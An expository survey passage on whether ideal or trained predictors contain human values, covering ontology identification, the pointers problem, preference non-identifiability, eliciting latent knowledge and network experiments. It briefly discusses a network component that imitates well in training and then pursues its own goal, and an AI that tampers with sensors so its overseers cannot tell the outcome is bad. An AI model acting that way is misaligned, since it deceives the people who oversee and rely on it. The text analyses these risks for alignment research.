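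Gwern Branwen's objection is a story in which an AI comes to believe it is the superintelligent villain of a text and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe such a villain's victory but can't write a plan that would work in the real world, so an imitation of the author couldn't either. They answer Christiano's simulators, discussed in the previous section, by repeating that a program can draw data from important worlds directly, without adding beings who choose to do so. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

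The remaining objection adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about neural networks. A part of the network with its own goal might imitate people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need beliefs about a world that lasts beyond the current computation, and that predicting people doesn't require those beliefs. During training, its only useful contribution would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, so they expect training to gradually remove the part with its own goal. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

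Several of these replies rest on judgments about which hypothesis is simpler, and nobody has measured the lengths of the programs involved. The conclusion also concerns only extinction, so it doesn't rule out other harms. An accurate imitation of a con artist, for example, would defraud people. And the observation that no human has ever controlled humanity is about people with one body and a normal lifespan. A million fast copies of Ruth would have powers that she never had, and her record at the office contains little evidence of how she would use them.

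## Could human values be found inside an accurate world model?

An agent can predict people well without sharing their goals, but its designers might build a goal out of its predictions. The model that forecasts Ruth's answers about the surprise party has to reflect somewhere that she wants to keep it secret. Designers could look for the part of the model that represents what people want and tell the agent to act on it. This is much like Hibbard's proposal to define utility on the learned model instead of on percepts. The designers would be searching a program that nobody wrote, and would need a way to tell when they had found the right part.

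### A goal about diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the task of matching a goal to the parts of an agent's model. Yudkowsky's example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* makes this more exact by counting any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom and scoring a whole history by the total time such atoms spend bound to exactly four others. This goal doesn't involve human values, so any remaining difficulty comes from connecting a goal to a world model.

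AIXI as it stands cannot have this goal, because its formula treats each hypothesis as a black box that reads actions and prints percepts. The designers know that the printed bits forecast the webcam's data, but they don't know how to interpret the program's working memory, which might hold a list of atoms in one program and a wave function in another. A program might even predict the webcam by simulating a civilisation in another universe, like the ones in Christiano's argument. To count diamonds in that case, a utility function would have to decode the other universe, locate its inhabitants' thoughts about our world and identify something like the concept of a diamond in them.

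Designers could instead allow only hypotheses in a format they understand. Arbital describes "AIXI-atomic", whose designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. Every hypothesis is a universe of indivisible atoms in which carbon has the label 6, so a short routine can measure diamond by counting the sixes bonded to four other sixes. Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, but AIXI-atomic has no quantum hypotheses. Its best remaining explanation is a universe of indivisible atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in our world.

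A person who wanted diamonds would simply decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding also means settling questions that the old goal left open, such as whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The category "person" raises similar questions once we describe minds by their parts. Chimpanzees have only some of the brain areas and abilities that people have, and even a complete list of these would not determine how much to care about chimpanzees.

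Arbital's main suggestion is to restrict the hypotheses to a language that makes objects and causes explicit but can still express any computable pattern of data. The best hypothesis might then contain a category for diamond, which designers could recognise by its structure or as the cause of pictures of diamonds. This would fail if the best hypothesis simulated some other program and the diamonds were represented only inside that program.

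A commenter on Arbital's page thinks the problem is an artefact of the example, because nobody would write a real goal by hand in terms of one physical theory. If a system learns from data what a programmer is, it can use the same method to work out what a programmer is under new physics. This avoids the crude failure of AIXI-atomic, but success then depends entirely on the learning method, and examples of diamonds or programmers may fit more than one concept.

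### When the model changes under the goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for translating an agent's goal from an old model to a new one. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces the ontology that defines its goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but then adopts a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms. AIXI avoids such crises because its percepts, including the reward, keep the same format when its model changes, but de Blanc wants agents to have goals about the world itself.

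Let *U*<sub>0</sub> be a utility function on the states of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each state *s* of the new model, a probability distribution over old states *t*. The translated utility is then the average

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{t}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

He chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other. To simulate the new model, he translates one of its states into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. He measures the discrepancy by the expected extra log loss, adds up the discrepancies for all actions and sensor readings in both directions, and has a computer search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

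He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. They matched the second and fourth of the five cells with the second and third of the old four, and the middle cell with each of those two with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the fourth of the five would now have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

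De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only if the models have a finite list of states and the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and it is too slow for large models. A program with just 1,000 bits of memory has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states. The method also compares states only by how they respond to the agent's actions and what the sensors show. Suppose both models have a state for a real diamond and another for a fake that no action or sensor can distinguish from it. Matching real with fake gives the same total discrepancy as matching real with real, so the method can't determine which match is correct.

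### Values about things nobody observes

People care about differences they cannot detect. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily somewhere, even though they will never find out. A false belief that the friend is happy would not be enough. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. The values are not a function of sense data, which don't reveal what became of the friend. People also don't value particular states of quantum fields, since they cared about their friends long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

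The pointers problem is to identify what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to these latent variables. Sometimes nothing does, as when a person sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the person's goal may no longer be defined.

Asking people doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide that none of the pictures show, the person may rank that world as highly as one without a genocide. The person will give low ranks to worlds in which news reports show mass graves. The AI could then learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they can judge an action only if they can predict its effects. A plan that involved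 genetic engineering would have meant nothing to a premodern thinker.

A person's behaviour doesn't fully reveal their values either, even if they are perfectly rational. Many people value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their choices can't show how much they value it.

Wentworth is more hopeful about variables such as "tree". Even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern that trees form. If Wentworth's work on natural latents succeeds, an AI's model could contain the same objects that people's values are about, but the AI would still have to learn what people want for those objects.

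### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect knowledge of behaviour is not enough for that remaining task. They assume that an observer knows a person's policy π, which gives the action the person takes in every possible situation. The observer's task is to split π into a reward function *R*, which assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

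Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one can always choose a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Suppose that Tom eats fruit at breakfast and cake at night. Most people would guess that he wants to eat healthily and that his willpower fails in the evening. The table compares this with four other explanations:

| Explanation | Breakfast reward (fruit, cake) | Night reward (fruit, cake) | Planner |
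|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the highest reward at breakfast and the lowest at night |
| Full rationality | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the highest reward |
| Indifference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes fruit at breakfast and cake at night, whatever the rewards |
| Anti-rationality | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lowest reward |
| Reversed weak will | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lowest reward at breakfast and the highest at night |

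Mindermann and Armstrong call full rationality, indifference and anti-rationality degenerate pairs, and one can construct them for any policy. The fully rational pair uses a reward *R*<sub>π</sub> that is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, so the person gets the maximum by definition. The indifferent pair has a reward of zero everywhere and puts the entire policy into the planner. The anti-rational pair reverses the sign of *R*<sub>π</sub> and has the planner minimise reward, so the two reversals cancel out. The same double reversal turns the weak-will explanation into its opposite, in which Tom hates fruit and gets what he wants only at night.

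These explanations predict identical meals, but they imply different actions for a helper. If Tom has a weak will, the helper should hide the cake. If he is fully rational, it should keep providing cake, and if he is indifferent, it has no reason to do anything. On the reversed explanation, it should hide the fruit. Mindermann and Armstrong also show how badly the helper could do, using regret, the difference between the best achievable total reward and what the helper achieves. Whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

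### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

Solomonoff induction usually deals with such ambiguity by preferring short descriptions. But the degenerate pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Since applying *p* to *R* produces π, a program for any pair that fits yields a program for π with only a little extra code:

$$K(\pi)\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1$$

In the other direction, a short piece of code turns a program for π into the indifferent pair, whose planner *p*<sub>π</sub> runs that program and ignores the reward:

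$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c_2\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

So no pair can be simpler than the indifferent one by more than a small constant. The fully rational and anti-rational pairs also need only a little more code than π.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Tom's policy takes 1 million bits, each degenerate pair takes 50 more, and the weak-will explanation takes 1,010,000. The odds against the weak-will explanation are then 2<sup>9,950</sup> to 1 relative to either degenerate pair. The weak-will explanation and its reversal are nearly the same length, because each is the other with two signs flipped. They might differ by a few bits, but which is shorter depends on the choice of universal machine.

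Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. They give arguments for this, but the theorem does not prove it. An account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choice is rational in well-known puzzles about gambles. A description of Tom's weaknesses therefore contains information about the person describing him that Tom's behaviour doesn't supply.

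The conjecture could be false, though. Mindermann and Armstrong themselves note that a reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than a policy is. A chess program with a goal and a search procedure is far shorter than a table of its moves, and the shortest program for Tom's behaviour might likewise contain his real goals and a procedure for pursuing them badly. The intended pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still not favour it, because the indifferent planner could run the same program, real goals included, with all of it labelled "planner". So the favoured model might contain people's values because they help predict behaviour, but simplicity would not show which variable to call the reward.

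Variables that are useful for prediction can also be the wrong ones for identifying people's values. People breathe out carbon dioxide all day, so a model that describes goals in terms of chemistry might treat emitting it as one of their goals. One suggestion is to describe people's values in a separate model that predicts less well but in which everyday human concepts are simple. Someone would have to choose that model for reasons other than its predictions.

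Other measures of simplicity don't remove the ambiguity. An appendix to the 2017 version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers penalties for running time, like the one in the speed prior. The indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy, so it does well on these measures too. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a combination of them could still meet the requirement, with a planner that is indifferent in some situations and fully rational in the rest. Designers could choose a universal machine that gives the intended pair the shortest code, but they would already need to know which pair that is.

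### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. To infer what someone wants, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Nobody can learn these from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

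The paper doesn't list all of these assumptions. Economists who infer preferences from purchases assume that buyers are rational, and much of machine learning assumes that people are rational apart from random errors. Both assumptions are too strong, because human errors are systematic. Mindermann and Armstrong think it is more promising to start from nearly rational behaviour and use data to adjust the planner, and they hope that a small set of assumptions will be enough.

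Another approach is to examine the procedure in a person's head that produces their actions. In an example from the 2017 appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing as if he has it. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two explanations give her opposite rewards but predict the same action. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because they were high or because they were low.

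A Solomonoff inductor whose favoured program simulates Alice's brain would contain this information. But extracting it requires knowing which pattern of brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, which is the ontology identification problem again, applied to a brain. Treating this internal information as evidence of what Alice wants also requires a normative assumption.

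Even if the intended pair were found, it might not be a safe goal. If Tom really values healthy food but his willpower fails, a helper that maximises his reward function does best by making him eat fruit every night, and brain surgery would be a good way to do it. The 2017 appendix concludes more generally that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from irrational people. It adds that the framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

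### Training a translator

Some researchers hope to start with facts that are easier to define than values. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly forecast it correctly without modeling the tampering. Adding cameras might help for a while, but people would have to keep adding more to guard against tampering by the system itself.

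Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide correct answers only for simple cases that they fully understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would give all of those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator searches these records for the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator answers "no" but the simulator answers "yes".

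More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two reporters, and mistakes in the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces people's errors. Preferring short reporters may not help either. The translator has to convert the predictor's ontology into ours, which could take a lot of code if the predictor is very sophisticated. If the predictor already models people, as an ideal one would, the simulator might reuse that model and need little additional code.

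The problem is easier than Mindermann and Armstrong's in one respect, because whether the diamond is on the pedestal is a question of fact that people can answer without deciding what is rational. Christiano and colleagues think honest answers to narrow questions like this might be enough to define an acceptable goal, even for a very powerful AI.

### Where would information about values come from?

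One objection is that even plain questions eventually involve values. Suppose an automatic method finds reporters that are guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the training data. People could then add the new cases to the data and run the method again. If they can always find another suitable predictor, the process can continue until it covers every case, including cases strange enough to make people revise their concepts.

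For example, a robot surgeon might turn a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Mirroring the diamond would change nothing its owner cares about. A reporter that correctly extended "healthy" and "in the vault" to mirrored dogs and diamonds would have to reflect what people value in each. But its training data contained only factual answers about ordinary cases, so it is unclear where this information could have come from. The objectors suspect that no method can meet both guarantees using such data. They have no formal proof, and they haven't shown that the repeated process would converge on full coverage.

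A common answer is that a reporter doesn't have to cover every case. It can reply "ambiguous" when someone grinds the diamond to dust, and a planner can choose plans that leave the diamond whole. There seem to be many cases, such as clever tampering with a camera, that people can't label but where the question's meaning is perfectly clear, and those are the cases the SmartVault's owner needs answered. Another answer is that the objection starts with questions that have definite answers but ends with cases where the question has lost its meaning. If the set of cases included these from the start, there would be little reason to believe that suitable predictors always exist.

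The objectors reply that a reporter also needs information about values to determine when to stop extending the labelled cases. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, but mirroring it is fatal, though all three are simple geometric operations. A rule against mirroring would still leave other cases like this. Defenders expect some extensions to be safe under weak assumptions, such as anything that follows logically from the labelled cases, so the process could stop at a limited set. The usefulness of that set would depend on how much of what matters to people it covers, which nobody has worked out.

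### Redirecting a search

If designers found a suitable concept, they would still have to make the agent act on it. With AIXI this is the easy part, because designers can replace the utility function. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes something similar for trained systems under the slogan "just retarget the search". If a system contains a general procedure that takes a target and searches for plans to reach it, designers could replace the existing target with the concept they found.

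Critics doubt that advanced systems will contain a planning procedure with its target stored in one place. Adults plan well, but it is hard to imagine a small brain edit that would make someone spend the next fifty years on a mathematical problem they had never cared about. Their goals seem to be spread across memories, habits and feelings, and they might notice the change and try to undo it. A defender can reply that people plan quite well for goals they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. Solving a problem in parts also requires applying the same abilities to one new target after another. This suggests that part of human planning can be directed at almost any target for a short time, though keeping it on that target for decades may be much harder.

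The designers would also have to decide which values to target. People's values change as they learn and reflect, and the direction of change may depend on how human minds work. Targeting only what people want today would ignore these changes. The values people would hold after much more thought are harder to locate, because the model may be able to predict what people actually do without representing those values.

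## What do trained neural networks show about the question?

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but researchers can train neural networks to predict data and then study them. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually to reduce the loss on examples. Experiments on these networks can show how close ordinary training comes to the universal prior, and whether good predictors learn a model of the world that people would recognise.

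### Training on the output of random programs

Running a universal machine on random bits for a limited time produces approximate samples from the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict such samples.

The toy example with four programs shows why this could work. Suppose a trainer draws programs A to D in proportion to their weights and shows a network only their outputs. Of the outputs that begin with 01, five in seven continue with 0. The network's average loss is lowest if it gives 0 a probability of 5/7, which is the mixture's forecast. A network trained on samples from a universal machine would learn *M* in the same way if it had unlimited data and could represent *M*, and if training found the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a version of this and call the assumptions about the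 network unrealistic.

Their machine has seven instructions and 17 output symbols, and stops each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so they used a distribution that yields interesting programs 137 times as often. They prove that, under mild conditions, this change is equivalent to switching to another universal machine, so the predictor remains universal.

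They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Each came in three sizes. Besides random programs, they used two other types of data:

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits whose odds depend on a varying number of earlier bits | The exact Bayesian mixture, which a known algorithm can compute | The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM (a recurrent network) came close |
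| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings | Correct answers | The largest transformer did best |
| Output of random programs | An upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss | Every architecture did better than the limit, and larger networks had lower losses |

The match with the exact mixture is the clearest evidence that a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian. The result for random programs is harder to interpret. The upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss comes from the prior probability of the one program that produced each sequence, with useless instructions removed. *M* adds up the probabilities of all programs with the same output, so the actual loss is lower, and nobody knows how far the networks were from it.

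Training on random programs also helped with the other data, though the transformers' accuracy on the 15 tasks improved only slightly. The transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. The 1,000-step limit also matters because it excludes the programs discussed in earlier sections, such as the exact rule for the million-cell Game of Life board, which took 10 billion steps to run.

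### A network's simplicity inside the universal prior

Solomonoff induction prefers short programs, but a network's parameters take up the same space whatever their values. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects the universal prior with another measure of simplicity, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. This theory applies to models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions, as is typical of neural networks.

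Some parameter settings have an expected loss within *t* of the lowest possible. As *t* shrinks towards zero, their share of the prior over parameters shrinks roughly like *t*<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model, each parameter adds 1/2 to λ. But if a model has two parameters that affect its predictions only through their product, and the best product is zero, then either parameter can take any value as long as the other is zero. Good settings are therefore more common, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1, which makes the model as simple as one with a single parameter.

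Let *X*<sup>*n*</sup> be *n* independent samples from a fixed distribution, *w*<sub>0</sub> the best setting of the parameters, and *L*<sub>*n*</sub>(*w*<sub>0</sub>) its average loss on the samples. With natural logarithms, Troiani and Murfet prove that

$$\log\frac{1}{M(X^n)}\ \le\ n\,L_n(w_0)+\log\frac{n^{\lambda}}{(\log n)^{m-1}}+C$$

where *m* is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the set of good settings, and *C* stands for an error that stays bounded with high probability. Solomonoff induction thus does almost as well as the best setting, with a penalty that grows mainly with λ log *n*, the logarithm of *n*<sup>λ</sup>. For a million samples, this term is about 10 bits if λ is 1/2 and 20 bits if λ is 1. The first figure agrees with Hutter's estimate for one parameter of a smooth model.

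The proof constructs a program that chooses a region of parameter settings at random and prints data with the probabilities given by the setting at the region's centre. As it prints more data, it repeatedly halves the region in every direction. By step *t* the region is so small that the error in the log probability of the next sample is at most 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>. These errors add up to at most π<sup>2</sup>/6, however many samples there are. The program therefore gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the prior-weighted average over all settings. Since one program of fixed length does this for every *n*, dominance gives the bound, and Watanabe's theorem supplies the term with λ.

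The theorem requires the parameters to lie in a bounded region. The model's probabilities must be computable, change smoothly with the parameters and never fall below some positive minimum. The samples must also be independent, which successive webcam frames are not.

The bound is most useful when the best parameter setting has no short description. Dominance alone would add the length of that setting written out in full, whereas the new bound adds only the length of a description of the model and of the parameters to the precision the data justify. But it is only an upper bound. Some other program may predict the data better and take most of the weight, so the theorem does not show that the universal prior and a trained network favour the same hypotheses. Ordinary training also produces one set of parameters instead of averaging over all possible sets. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff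 induction can disagree forever, as Sterkenburg's dilemma showed, so a network that approximates it well on some data need not do so on other data.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's mechanics.

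Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The network predicted held-out orbits very well. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

They then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on a new task. In Newton's mechanics, what happens next depends on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state. If the network relied on the state, it should learn a simple function of the state from a few examples and apply it correctly to new cases. They tested this with 100 sets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

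In another test, the network received 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force's strength in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for formulas that summarised its answers. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), where *m*<sub>1</sub> is a mass, so distance had no effect. A simple method that looked up the most similar known states recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

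However, the data gave little reason to expect the network to learn Newton's force law rather than Kepler's ellipses. Vafa and colleagues calculated the paths by solving Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another, so ellipses fit the data as well as a force law does. An ideal inductor might also favour a program that computes ellipses if that program were shorter. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass hardly affects its path, so the positions don't reveal it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed in much the same way.

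They found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. But when the transformer was fine-tuned on an arbitrary label for each board, it scored only 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same answer to different move lists that led to the same board, while an untrained network scored 0.71. The trained networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Training on moves still helped with some new questions. For example, the transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96% of the time with that training and 75% without it. It had evidently learned something useful about the board, even if it did not treat the board as a single state.

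A model can also have a concept and not use it when it would help. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly gave poor estimates of the missing values, although their training text would have covered Newton's law many times. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

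### Finding forces inside the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to some quantity. The probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a useless one. Liu and colleagues argue that such a poor map of space makes it hard to work out the distances that Newton's law requires.

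They then trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions each network could use:

| Past positions available | *R*<sup>2</sup> for the force | *R*<sup>2</sup> for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two recent positions give the planet's approximate position and velocity, which is enough to predict its motion with Newton's mechanics. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, and these networks predicted long stretches of the orbit more accurately. Networks trained on the same kind of data thus learned a Newtonian or a Keplerian model, depending on how many past positions they could use.

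Solomonoff induction always uses the whole record of positions, so it isn't restricted to the last two. It could also move beyond ellipses if the planets visibly disturbed one another's orbits. A program with a force law would then predict better than one with fixed ellipses, and its better predictions would eventually outweigh any extra length.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning in the orbit experiment destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left the network's parameters fixed and applied a linear probe. On systems outside the range of the training data, they report correlations above 0.90 between the probe's estimates and the true physical quantities, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the network ignore speed and distance, which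 change along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, a network that had predicted the explosion badly gave accurate estimates of energy after fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues had already questioned probes because a probe may recover several different descriptions of the same state from a network's internal numbers without showing which of them the network uses. The gliders in the Game of Life raised the same distinction between extracting a concept and using it. A successful linear probe shows that a small amount of code can extract the force. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the network's representation of the force and check that the predicted orbit changes to match.

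Physical knowledge can improve predictions even when training on prediction alone has not produced that knowledge. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict orbits and also to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along its orbit. These networks predicted positions better, although they didn't use the reported value to make their predictions. In a test with images of a swinging pendulum, one system predicted features of future images, while another calculated the motion from a learned energy function. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the first system and 13 degrees for the second.

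This fits the webcam example, in which the physical program won because it kept predicting better. But Christou and colleagues gave the mechanical system the form of the equations and trained it on correct accelerations, so the experiment doesn't show that a predictor would discover mechanics from the images alone.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they represent data in more similar ways, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality. If networks trained only on text learned the same concepts as networks trained only on images, that would support Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts.

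A representation here is the list of numbers that a network produces internally when it processes an item. We can treat each list as a point in space, so items with similar lists lie close together. The original test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it found the *k* nearest pictures in an image network's space and the *k* captions nearest to its own in a language network's space, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. If *k* is 10, two unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance.

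*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse similarities. Suppose 11 of the 1,024 pictures show dogs. Two networks that can recognise dogs will find the same ten neighbours for each dog, even if they disagree about everything else to do with dogs. With a million pictures, there might be 10,000 dogs, and the networks would have to agree on which ten are most like each one. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapsed as they added data unless they increased *k* in proportion. Stronger language models and more detailed captions did not produce fine-grained agreement either.

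Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after randomly shuffling which items belong together. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry. Larger networks still agreed more about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. For example, two networks might agree that a wolf's nearest neighbour is a dog, while one treats the two animals as almost identical and the other treats them as quite different.

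*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the correction as a sign that some of the reported agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more common as networks grow. It suggests a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which different networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. That version is closer to the convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction, but it supports step 5 less, because networks can share a statistical model without sharing parts.

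Whether two networks count as having converged also depends on how they are compared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes listing all the tests of similarity that two networks pass, instead of giving a single score. The natural latent theorem counts two latents as equivalent whenever each determines the other. Two networks could meet this standard and still arrange the same items very differently. They could also agree on most of the items' nearest neighbours without meeting it.

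### Comparing networks with people

Step 5 concerns human concepts, so agreement among networks is not enough to support it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to human brains, treating images, text and brain activity as different views of the same reality. If networks approach an ideal representation as they become larger and more capable, and brains have a similar one, then those improvements should also make networks' representations more like brain activity. The study therefore tests whether the factors that are supposed to make networks converge also predict a closer match with the brain.

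Even a close match between a language model's groupings and people's would be ambiguous. People write about dogs and wolves together more often than about dogs and lamps, so grouping the animals as people do helps a model predict human writing. The model could learn this grouping without any access to animals, and the grouping might not have been useful if the text had come from aliens who sorted things differently.

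Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an advantage of human-written text, because it prepares a model for tasks people care about. A random program has only a tiny chance of printing the works of Shakespeare. The same fact is a problem for the simplicity-prior argument, because it puts a language model in the position of Ebtekar and colleagues' learner with a copy of the World Wide Web. Networks trained on images depend less on human language, but people still decide what to photograph and how to frame it.

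Networks might also agree with people because both have limited computation. If natural data behaved like rule 54 in Finzi and colleagues' experiments on epiplexity, networks could become more like people as they grew, up to the largest size anyone can build, while an ideal predictor could still be quite different from people.

Finally, networks learn some patterns more easily than others. Some of these biases may resemble the universal prior's, since Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that untrained networks already favour simple functions. Others come from design choices, such as the 7,000 bins and the number of past positions in the orbit experiments. Solomonoff induction has no bins or memory limit, but its biases depend on the choice of universal machine. Whether a network finds Newton's law is therefore weak evidence about an ideal inductor, which might find the law when the network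 doesn't, or represent the force differently when the network does.
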